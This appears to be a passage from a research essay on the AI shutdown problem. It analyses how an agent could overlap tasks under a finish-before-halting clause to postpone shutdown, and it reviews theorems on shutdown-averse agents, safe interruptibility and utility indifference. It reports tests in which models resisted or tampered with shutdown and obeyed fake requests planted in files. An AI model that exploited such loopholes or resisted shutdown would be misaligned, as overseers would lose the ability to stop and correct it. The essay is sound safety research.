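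A designer who penalised overlap itself would often be penalising good practice. An agent that copies archives may start the next copy early because the connection between the data centres would otherwise stand idle. Overlap then makes the work more efficient, and an agent with no information about shutdown would do it too. Soares and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their model. An act can be innocent even if it takes extra effort and makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. For example, an agent may work harder to ensure that a new subagent accepts correction, and the programmers may trust the agent more as a result.

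An agent that overlaps tasks to save time and one that does so to avoid a gap between them could produce identical logs for months. Their behaviour would diverge only when overlap began to slow the work down. The first agent would then stop overlapping tasks, while the second would continue for as long as the work it expected to protect was worth more than the delay.

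## Whether every agent that disprefers shutdown has the incentive

If an agent loses nothing by overlapping tasks, even a slight preference for running over halting gives it a reason to overlap them. In the test p × V > C, C, the loss from overlapping, is then zero, and p × V is positive whenever the agent sees some chance of a shutdown request and has something to lose by halting. But overlapping often has a downside, and an agent's attitude to shutdown can change once somebody asks for it. So the claim that every agent that disprefers shutdown will overlap its tasks is too strong.

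### What Thornley's theorems add

Thornley's theorems extend the argument beyond expected-utility maximisers. He imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it carries on with the same prospects whichever option it took. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably try to prevent the press if it meets six conditions:

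- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do then.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what happens as a result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between two prospects that it rates equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
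- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

The result depends mostly on the last condition. Preventing the press shifts probability from one outcome to another that the agent prefers. The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because in this model the agent gives up nothing by preventing the press.

We can apply the theorem to overlapping tasks by replacing the button press with a halt at the next gap between tasks. Leaving a gap then corresponds to leaving the button alone, and starting a new task before the current one ends corresponds to preventing the press, because it lowers the chance of a halt. The conditions about consistent preferences stay the same because they don't involve the button. The condition about thinking ahead also still applies, but the agent now has to predict that it will keep overlapping tasks, since a single overlap gains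 it only one more task.

The condition about influencing the button is easier to meet when the agent overlaps its tasks, because the agent then only has to be indifferent to starting tasks early. Developers have little reason to train it to have a preference against doing so.

However, the theorem assumes that overlap changes only the probability of a halt. This is often false, because overlap can also slow the agent's work. The theorem therefore covers overlap only when it has no downside and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. In other cases, the agent has to weigh the downside against the lower chance of a halt.

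The theorem also would not apply to an agent that had no preference about whether it halts. Thornley shows that such indifference is hard to achieve if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it rates a short run with three facts equal to a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with three. So it can rate each short run equal to at most one long run, and can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the rest it has a preference, though it may sometimes prefer the shorter run, and then it has no reason to avoid a gap.

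Thornley's theorem on patience takes costs into account. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is a modest degree of patience. Compare three runs:

| Run | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 facts | 101 facts, then shutdown |
| B | 50 facts | 0 facts, then shutdown |
| C | 50 facts | Shutdown at the start of the day |

The agent prefers A to B because it is patient. If it gains nothing from an idle day before shutdown, it is indifferent between B and C. It must therefore prefer A to C, so it would give up all 50 of today's facts to avoid being shut down tomorrow morning. A more patient agent would give up even more. In general, the theorem shows that patient agents with complete preferences will make sacrifices either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one, depending on which they prefer.

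This reasoning compares whole runs, so it works just as well if a halt replaces the button press. It also suggests that the agent would lose little by overlapping tasks. If overlap slowed its work by a tenth, it would lose only five of today's facts. Thornley thinks the key question for designers who rely on impatience is whether people can ensure that the agent actually loses more by manipulating the button than it would accept. With overlap, they may have trouble ensuring that it loses anything, since starting tasks early sometimes makes work more efficient.

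### When a request changes what the agent prefers

The test for overlap can include Thorstad's point that some of an agent's goals may conflict with staying on. Let D be the number of points the agent loses, by its own standards, if it keeps running after someone has asked it to stop. It loses these points only if a request is waiting, so overlap pays when

p × (V − D) > C

The earlier agent has 200 points of future work, faces a 5% chance of a request, and loses 4 points if it overlaps its tasks. If D is 0, it overlaps them. If D is 150, overlapping protects only 2.5 points on average, so the agent leaves a gap. But once the request has arrived, p is 1, and overlapping protects 50 points for the same loss of 4. So a moderate respect for human wishes can stop an agent from overlapping tasks in advance, but not once somebody asks it to stop. If D is greater than V, the agent never gains by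 overlapping to avoid a halt, however likely a request is.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem on the grounds that an agent's preferences may change once someone makes a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. Thornley's theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may make a request, and gives two reasons why this could change the agent's choice.

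One reason such an agent may prefer to halt when asked is that the request is evidence. People who ask an agent to stop may have noticed a danger that it has missed. Suppose the agent that copies archives expects 200 points from future copying, but sees a 0.1% chance that it is damaging the originals, which would cost 10,000 points. Continuing is worth 190 points. If the request leads it to raise its estimate of that chance to 5%, continuing is worth −300, and it would rather halt. The other reason is that an agent that cares about human preferences may dislike ignoring a request even if it is happy to carry on when nobody has made one. Such an agent doesn't meet Thornley's condition that only the results of trying to influence the button matter.

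An agent that would want to halt when asked has no reason to overlap tasks in advance, because the overlap would only keep it running after a request, when it would rather halt. It might still prefer that nobody ask, so Thornley's worry that an agent might try to influence whether a request arrives remains even without the incentive to overlap tasks.

How much this helps depends on the request. Thorstad considers agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, where a shutdown request is strong evidence that continuing would go very badly. He says that defenders of the shutdown problem would need to show that such agents would be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. But people also shut systems down for maintenance or to save money. If a routine request raised the archive agent's estimate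 of the danger from 0.1% to only 0.2%, continuing would still be worth 180 points, and only the agent's respect for the request could make it halt. An agent might therefore obey an urgent warning but still overlap its tasks after a routine request.

### The dispute over instrumental convergence

Omohundro and Bostrom's thesis about intermediate aims such as self-preservation is called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. He could better achieve his goals if he were a billionaire, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, an agent might benefit from never having to halt and still not find it worthwhile to overlap its tasks.

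Gallow also asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He models this by choosing the desires at random, without favouring any outcome. In a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. So if the agent's only decision were whether to overlap two tasks or leave a gap between them, it would be as likely to overlap them as to leave the gap.

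A series of choices gives a different result. In one of Gallow's examples, each day an agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and nothing else distinguishes them, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will probably wait. Halting also ends the game, so this bias towards keeping options open gives some support to the case for overlap.

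But a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random, it is more likely to play roulette. Gallow also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, which may counteract the first. In an online discussion of a draft, he said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a commenter's example of an agent seeking power. He also finds that agents will often tend to preserve their desires, which could matter if people plan to shut an agent down to change its desires.

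In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that predictions of power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what agents are like and what motivates them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Sharadin argues that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. For overlap, promotion can be defined by expected utility, so that an action promotes the agent's goal if it raises the expected total.

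Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. We can't always tell which option gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. Running and halting are easier to compare than most options, because an agent that keeps running can usually halt later, while a halted agent can't restart itself. The comparison is less clear if the agent cares about when it halts, since waiting until six removes the option of halting at five.

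*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies directly to Gallow. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that human override disadvantages the agent, so it doesn't need any assumption about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The same is true of the argument about overlap, which starts with an agent that already prefers to keep running. To predict what a particular agent will do, we still need to estimate p, V and C. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise concludes that the philosophical criticisms don't refute the safety concern but do change what researchers need to show with evidence.

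### Agents that would rather run but don't overlap

Some agents lose something if they are shut down, but have no reason to overlap their tasks. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It fails if it is shut down on the way to the shop, but a finish-before-halting clause lets it complete the delivery, after which it has nothing left to gain by staying on. An agent with ten deliveries to make may overlap them, but it too has nothing left to gain once the tenth is done.

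This safeguard depends on the agent knowing clearly when it is finished. If it wants to be certain that the milk has arrived, it may keep checking. Suppose the delivery is worth 1 point and the agent is 99% sure that it succeeded. Another check can gain it at most 0.01 points, so a penalty of 0.02 points per check would be enough to stop it. Without a penalty, it might never stop, although it would then be prolonging one task rather than overlapping several.

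Heavy discounting can also stop an agent from overlapping its tasks in advance, but the earlier agent with a discount factor of 0.9 still overlapped them after a request. Its discount factor, γ, would have to be far lower to prevent that too. Suppose a request is waiting and the current task is in its last step. Starting another task now loses the agent 0.1 points but lets it keep running and earn 1 point at every later step. Ignoring the small losses from later overlaps, those future points are worth γ / (1 − γ) now, which is less than 0.1 only if γ is below about 0.09. With a γ that low, the agent would value a point two steps away at less than a hundredth of a point now.

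Some kinds of work offer better protection because overlapping tasks is very inefficient or impossible. An agent that runs a single crane can't start a second lift while a beam is hanging from the hook, even if it wants to keep running. The protection is weaker where overlap is possible but inefficient. With the same 200 points of future work and 5% chance of a request, an agent that would lose 12 points by overlapping tasks has no reason to do so in advance, because the expected benefit is only 10 points. After a request, it would have to lose more than 200 points for overlap to be a bad choice. The crane agent could also get around its limit if it could start a task on another machine and the clause counted that task as the agent's own.

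A very capable agent might be able to manage a hundred overlapping tasks and still dislike the delay that overlap causes to each of them. So we can't assume that more capable agents would always see little downside to overlap. Gallow warns against a similar assumption about the downsides of acquiring resources. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires.

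An agent might also not know about the clause. In Thornley's model, the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that believes it will halt immediately when asked has no reason to choose overlap. An agent that is unsure about the clause has a weaker reason. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that an open task would delay the halt, then with 200 points of future work and a 5% chance of a request, overlap protects just 1 point on average. But ignorance is an unreliable safeguard, because the agent could read the rule in its instructions or work it out after seeing other agents finish their tasks before they halt. Until then, it might look for a different way to avoid shutdown, such as disabling the button.

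Finally, an agent may care about the purpose of a request. Suppose an overseer asks the archive agent to stop because the receiving data centre is about to lose power. The clause exists to prevent corrupted copies, so an agent that shares this aim will finish the current copy if there is time and won't start another. Even if it preferred to keep running before the request and still has archives to copy, it halts because it now values the overseer's aim more than the extra copies.

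An agent that cares only about following the rules could still keep running forever under a loosely worded clause, by always starting a new task before finishing the last. Respecting human preferences therefore removes the incentive only if the agent also respects what people want the clause to do. Even then, the agent could misjudge their purpose, for example by deciding that the overseer would want it to copy the remaining archives before shutting down.

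### The claim that survives

These cases narrow the claim. An agent has an incentive to keep overlapping its tasks for as long as six conditions hold. It would rather keep running even after a request to shut down, it has more to gain from further work, and it decides when its tasks start. It believes that an open task will postpone the shutdown, and it thinks a request may come or knows that one has. It also expects the work it protects to be worth more than what it loses by overlapping tasks. The agent's other goals can be anything, provided that both values in this last comparison take them into account.

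Each counterexample denies one of the premises of the original argument, or shows that the premise needs to be more precise:

| Agent | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Has a single bounded task | It values things that it can get only by continuing to run, since nothing is left to gain once the task is done |
| Discounts the future heavily | Overlap costs less than the work it protects, at least before a request arrives |
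| Finds overlap costly | Overlap costs less than the work it protects; if it can't run two tasks at once, it also lacks the necessary control over when tasks start |
| Doesn't know about the clause | It halts only when no task is open, which has to be something the agent believes as well as a fact |
| Cares about the purpose of the request | It values continuing to run, which has to remain true after someone asks it to stop |

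## Whether training produces the behaviour, and what tests of current models show

An agent can meet all six conditions and still leave gaps between its tasks. It has an incentive to overlap them, in the sense that doing so would serve its goals, but it might never discover this, just as a person who would save money by switching banks may never look into it. An AI agent could come to act on the incentive because training rewards overlap until the agent does it routinely, or because the agent reads the clause and works out what it permits.

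### What a learner has to experience

In reinforcement learning, developers let an agent act, score the results with numerical rewards, and adjust the agent to make it more likely to repeat behaviour that led to higher scores. This works even if the agent has no concept of shutdown, but the agent can learn only from what happens during training.

An agent can learn that overlapping its tasks postpones shutdown only if it receives shutdown requests in training and is allowed to finish its tasks first. If developers end every training run by killing the program, the agent never experiences this grace period. Suppose instead that a shutdown request arrives in one run out of a hundred, and that the agent, which still acts partly at random, starts a new task before finishing the current one in 5% of those runs. Only 5 runs in 10,000 then contain the relevant experience. That may be enough, because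 a simulated agent can go through a million runs, about 500 of which would include it.

For training to produce this behaviour, the agent also has to keep earning reward during the grace period. Suppose each archive is worth 10 points once copied, and a shutdown request arrives at hour 5. A run that halts at hour 10 scores 10 points, but a run that starts a second copy at hour 8 scores at least 20. If the developers stop counting reward at hour 5, the two runs score the same and training favours neither. But training then gives the agent no reason to complete the first copy properly, which was the purpose of the clause.

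Finally, training has to credit the extra points to the choice that produced them. The agent starts the second copy at hour 8, but the reward arrives at hour 18. If the developers score each copy as a separate run, a choice made during the first copy is credited only with the first copy's score. Starting the second copy early doesn't raise that score, and training discourages it if it slows the first copy down. An agent that practises on one task at a time, as in many coding exercises, has no tasks to overlap, so it can't learn the behaviour this way.

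An agent could also learn to overlap its tasks without ever receiving a shutdown request during training. If starting the next task early makes the work more efficient, training will reinforce this habit, and the agent may continue it during its first grace period. Training can also shape an agent's attitude to the length of its runs more directly. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to do this by penalising agents that keep choosing runs of the same length.

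### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some learning methods don't teach an agent to avoid interruptions, even when interruptions reduce its reward. Thorstad lists their work among the formal results that people use to argue against the claim that agents are hard to shut down.

Their opening example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth about 0.5 points on average. Because the robot learns as if the interruptions were part of the task, it learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

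Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a fixed set of actions, such as standing still, replaces whatever the agent would have chosen. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, it eventually learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s. When the agent takes a step, earns a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, both methods move the old estimate some way towards a target:

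Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimate for the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Suppose the operator makes the agent stand still in state s′. Q-learning bases its estimate for going to s′ on the best action available there, even if the agent didn't take it, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the action the agent took, which was to stand still, so its estimate falls.

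In a small example from the paper, an agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 points per step, or it can move on and earn 1 point per step but risk an interruption that forces it to take a worthless action. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving on is worth 2 points if nobody interrupts. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1.75, while staying put is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to stay put, where it earns a tenth less per step but the operator can't interrupt it. Q-learning learns to move on. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa can be repaired by changing its update during an interruption to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, meaning its usual way of choosing, instead of the action the operator imposed.

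These proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the agent can get from any situation to any other and that it keeps trying every action in every situation. Interruptions therefore have to fail now and then during learning, although the failures can become steadily rarer. A permanent shutdown doesn't meet these conditions, because the agent can't get back from it. To meet them, the developers would have to restart the agent after each halt and let it continue learning. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic computable world, but no computer could run this agent.

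### When the agent chooses the moment

In the 2016 model, an interruption takes effect wherever the operator's rule applies. Under a finish-before-halting clause, it takes effect only when the agent has no open task, a situation the agent can avoid. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the result, because Orseau and Armstrong allow the interruption rule to depend on the agent's situation. A designer could therefore write the clause as "interrupt whenever a request is waiting and no task is open". Q-learning would then estimate the value of a gap between tasks as if the agent could always start its next task afterwards, so avoiding a gap would have no estimated advantage.

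However, this works only if training records the halt as an imposed action. Many training set-ups end the run when the agent halts and assign zero value to everything afterwards. The halt is then part of the agent's environment, so Q-learning takes it into account.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the work after the next gap is worth 50 points, there is a 10% chance that a request is waiting in that gap, and starting the next task early loses 2 points. Later gaps and discounting are left out, and interruptions almost always succeed.

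| Learning method | How training records the halt | Value of leaving a gap | Value of overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | As an imposed action | **50** | 48 |
| Sarsa | As an imposed action | 45 | **48** |
| Q-learning | As the end of the run | 45 | **48** |

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems also apply only if something outside the agent enforces the clause. A separate program that stops the agent at the first gap interrupts it in their sense, because the program imposes an action, but nobody interrupts the agent if the designers rely on it to halt by itself.

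Even the first row of the table offers less protection than it seems to. A safely interruptible agent learns as though halts never happened, so it has no motive either to avoid a gap between tasks or to leave one. If starting tasks early made the work 2 points better instead of 2 points worse, the agent would overlap them for that reason alone, and with enough work to do, it would never halt. Safe interruptibility can remove the incentive to postpone a shutdown, but it can't ensure that an agent under a loosely worded clause will shut down.

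Orseau and Armstrong left two questions open. First, they weren't sure whether all learning methods, policy search for example, can easily be made safely interruptible. Policy-search methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly rather than through a table of estimates, and they include the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. Second, they set aside interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour's shutdown at two every morning. They wrote that the agent should then accept the interruption and also arrange its current tasks so that they suffer as little as possible, which might need "a completely different solution". A finish-before-halting clause requires much the same thing.

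### Goals that fit the training data

Training might also produce overlap indirectly, by giving the agent a goal that makes overlap useful in a situation that never came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that this kind of outcome is likely.

Many goals would produce the same behaviour during training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far end. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit the training behaviour the training-compatible goals, and they assume that the agent ends up with one of these at random, each equally likely.

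Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Some compatible goals make shutting down the best choice because they assign it a high reward. Each such goal can be changed by swapping two rewards, so that the high reward moves from being shut down to a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The new goal fits the training data just as well, since neither state came up in training. But an agent with the new goal carries on, because it can then keep collecting the high reward. If there are n states of this kind, every goal that favours shutting down has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

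The agent also has to be patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. Suppose it needs three steps to reach a state and can then stay there. At a discount factor of 0.5, all its visits to that state together count for half as much as one immediate visit, so the swap may not change its choice. At 0.9, they count for as much as 8.1 immediate visits.

We can apply this to the clause by replacing "shut down" with "leave a gap while a request is waiting". Under the same assumptions, most training-compatible goals would lead the agent to avoid leaving that gap. It could do so by starting another task, which the clause allows, or by disabling the mechanism. The theorem gives the share of goals that favour avoiding the halt, but not the method an agent would use.

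How much this shows about real agents depends mainly on how realistic the random draw is. CoinRun gives a reason for doubt, because both goals fitted the training levels, but the agent behaved as if it had one of them, and a count of compatible goals could not have predicted which. If training tends to produce some kinds of goal more than others, the share of goals that favour carrying on may be a poor guide to the one the agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax or investigate. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any it met in training.

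That last assumption limits the argument. If developers train the agent with the clause and it learns to halt at the first gap, then goals that would have kept it running in those situations no longer fit the training data. So the argument applies best to an agent that first encounters the clause after deployment.

### Reading the clause

A language model can reach the same behaviour without this training history. Suppose its instructions include the sentence "If you receive a shutdown request, finish any open tasks before you halt." The model can infer that it can delay the halt by opening another task. Models that plan software projects over many steps can certainly make an inference this short, so the conditions about requests, rewards and credit in training don't apply to them. It is uncertain whether they are inclined to act on it.

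The best evidence comes from tests in which somebody tells a model to stop before it has finished its work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, reports the best-known series. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, each model learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

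Much of this behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed the instructions. Thorstad reports that when the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate of interference fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt added that compliance mattered more than "literally any other instruction". But the researchers also found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly told not to.

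Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded in 2025 that the instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to complete a set of problems and to let a script interrupt them, with little indication of how to do both. According to Thorstad, the team found that resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. It also vanished when the models were told that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If self-preservation explained the resistance, this information should have increased it, so the result counts against that explanation.

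This reply is reassuring about the models' motives but less so about the clause. It suggests that some models finish their tasks when an instruction to finish conflicts with an instruction to stop and neither clearly takes priority. A loosely worded finish-before-halting clause builds that conflict into the rules. An agent could then keep working without any desire to survive, just by resolving the ambiguity in favour of its tasks.

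### Stopping in the middle of coding work

*ShutdownMod* addresses one source of ambiguity by letting models check who sent the request. The researchers took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off, added a request to stop, and presented it to a model as its own situation. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The researchers planned 63,000 trials, using seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points for each task or session. They excluded a small share of the replies, mostly because of formatting errors.

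The material came from SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers). The last five rows of the table give percentages of the replies that did not comply.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that did not comply | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Highest rate for one model | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
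| Put the task first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Described the work as nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Found the request suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Gave no reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Came after a successful signature check | 25.1% | 11.4% | 60.8% |

Most models nearly always stopped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most about 0.3% of trials on any of the three collections. Models gave reasons related to unfinished work in a quarter to a third of the failures, or roughly 2 replies per thousand on SWE-bench, 10 on Terminal-Bench and 5 on SWE-chat. Another model classified these stated reasons, and the researchers don't treat them as proof of what caused the behaviour.

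The instructions permitted models to postpone the shutdown, which is the closest thing in the test to a finish-before-halting clause. Combining the reported shares shows that models chose this option in fewer than 1% of replies on each collection. On SWE-chat, where postponing was most common, about a third of the models' postponements came with a statement that accepted the shutdown without asking for a delay, so some models may have picked the wrong command rather than tried to gain time. Other models recognised that the request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown to finish something.

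The wording of the request affected the results in a way that fits a tendency to finish the task. On all three collections, models complied most often when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, which left them no reason to finish. Models that failed to comply usually put the task first when the request announced a scheduled shutdown, but when it announced an emergency in production, they usually doubted that it was real. An agent may therefore be more inclined to finish its work when the request seems routine. However, the six requests differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

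Progress through the task seemed to matter on SWE-bench, where overall non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a recording to 1.2% in the last. No model described its work as nearly finished in the first 40% of a recording, but about 3 replies in every thousand did so in the last fifth. The other two collections showed no such rise in non-compliance, and on Terminal-Bench the rate was lowest at the end. If models are less likely to stop when a task is almost complete, overlapping copies could make the problem worse, because an agent that starts a ten-hour copy every hour always has one that will finish within the hour.

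Models complied much less often when they had no way to check the signature. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate of non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's from zero to 23%. Models most often failed to comply with a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) and must stop immediately. Some treated this as a deadline. Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". High compliance didn't always reflect good judgement. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

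Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. The non-compliance rate on SWE-chat was between the rates for the two benchmarks, so the more realistic setting didn't reveal much hidden resistance. But the judges' estimates may not match how the transcripts looked to the models being tested.

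### Permission and usefulness

Testing whether models obey direct orders covers only part of the problem of overlap, because an agent that overlaps its tasks under the loosest clause isn't disobeying anything. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models respond when a shortcut is forbidden, permitted, useful or useless. It gave them seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In two of the tasks, something was about to be switched off, either a training run that cost too much or a virtual machine needed for unfinished analyses. The agent could ask for an extension through the official procedure or tamper with the shutdown controls.

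Across all seven tasks, models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate varied with the circumstances:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 1.9% |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 0.5% |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 17.6% |

Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut overall. They were most likely to take it when they couldn't complete the task otherwise, although more than half of the 86 cases occurred while the official procedure still worked. In 74 of the 83 cases the researchers confirmed from transcripts, the model tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests.

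For an agent under a loose clause, overlap resembles the second row of the table because it is permitted and helps get more work done. When the official procedure worked, models took permitted shortcuts about four times as often as forbidden ones. That is a reason to expect more overlap than outright resistance, but even the permitted shortcuts were uncommon, and none involved starting a new task to delay a halt.

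The results are also a reason not to treat resistance as a fixed trait of a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that took shortcuts most often, in 16.7% of runs, but in *ShutdownMod* it complied with nearly every request it could verify.

### From finishing one task to overlapping many

All of these experiments give the model one job at a time, so they can show whether models tend to finish a task before shutting down, but not what happens when tasks overlap. *ShutdownMod* also blocks any further commands and ends after one reply, or two if the model checks the signature, so it can't show whether a model that kept working would have stopped a minute later.

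Overlap requires the agent to make the same kind of choice repeatedly. If Qwen's 11.7% rate on Terminal-Bench applied independently to each choice, the model would keep going five times in a row only about once in 46,000 attempts. But the choices probably aren't independent, because a decision to put the task first stays in the model's record, and the reason for it may still apply at the next choice. The chance of a long delay could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 11.7%, and a test with one reply can't narrow that range.

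*ShutdownMod* leaves two other gaps that bear on overlap. It doesn't measure what an agent does before the request arrives, so it wouldn't detect one that had arranged its work in advance to outlast any request. It also covers only goals given in the instructions. A model with a goal of its own, left over from training, would have more reason to avoid halting once the assigned work was done.

A direct test would give an agent several tasks that it could run in parallel, include the clause about finishing tasks in its instructions, and send a genuine shutdown request while one task was open. Half the runs could use the loose wording, under which any open task postpones the shutdown. The other half could freeze the list of tasks when the request arrives, so that adding new ones would not gain the agent any time. If overlapping tasks also slowed the work slightly, an agent that cared only about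 efficiency would avoid overlap under both wordings. An agent that overlapped tasks more under the loose wording would be responding to the delay in shutdown.

The testers would need many runs, each continuing through many tasks. If only one run in a hundred led to sustained overlap, they would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also have to record both when somebody sent the stop request and when the model received it. If the agent's software holds new messages until the current run ends, the request can wait in the queue while the agent starts one task after another, and the delay is then not evidence about the model's willingness to halt.

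## Whether utility indifference removes the incentive

A shutdown-averse agent overlaps its tasks to protect the work it would lose by halting. If it received something of equal value when it halted, it would have no reason to do this. Utility indifference applies this idea to shutdown in general. Armstrong (2010) introduces it in *Utility indifference* with an AI whose overseer has a detonator and is ready to destroy it if it turns against people. Normally the AI would have a reason to seize the detonator or gain control of the overseer. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, seizing the detonator would only make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail. The designer can make the AI indifferent in this way without understanding its goals, as long as they can adjust its utility function.

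### The formula and what follows from it

In the 2015 model, the agent acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's method to this model by defining the agent's utility as

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f, if somebody presses it

where

f = (expected U_N if nobody presses it) − (expected U_S if somebody does)

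Both expectations depend on the agent's first action, so f does too. Adding the expected U_N compensates the agent for the utility it loses by stopping ordinary work, which removes its reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the expected U_S cancels the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

In the earlier table of button choices, the agent gave up 1 of its 10 points of ordinary work to make a press unlikely when the shutdown reward was 4 and likely when it was 20. Under the new formula, leaving the button alone is worth 10 points and either kind of interference is worth 9, whatever the shutdown reward is. This is because f adds 6 points to a reward of 4 and subtracts 10 from a reward of 20, bringing both to 10.

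Soares and colleagues prove that once somebody has pressed the button, an agent with this utility function maximises U_S, because f depends only on the first action and no longer affects the agent's choice. They also prove that before a press, the agent won't give up any ordinary utility to change the chance of one. It acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

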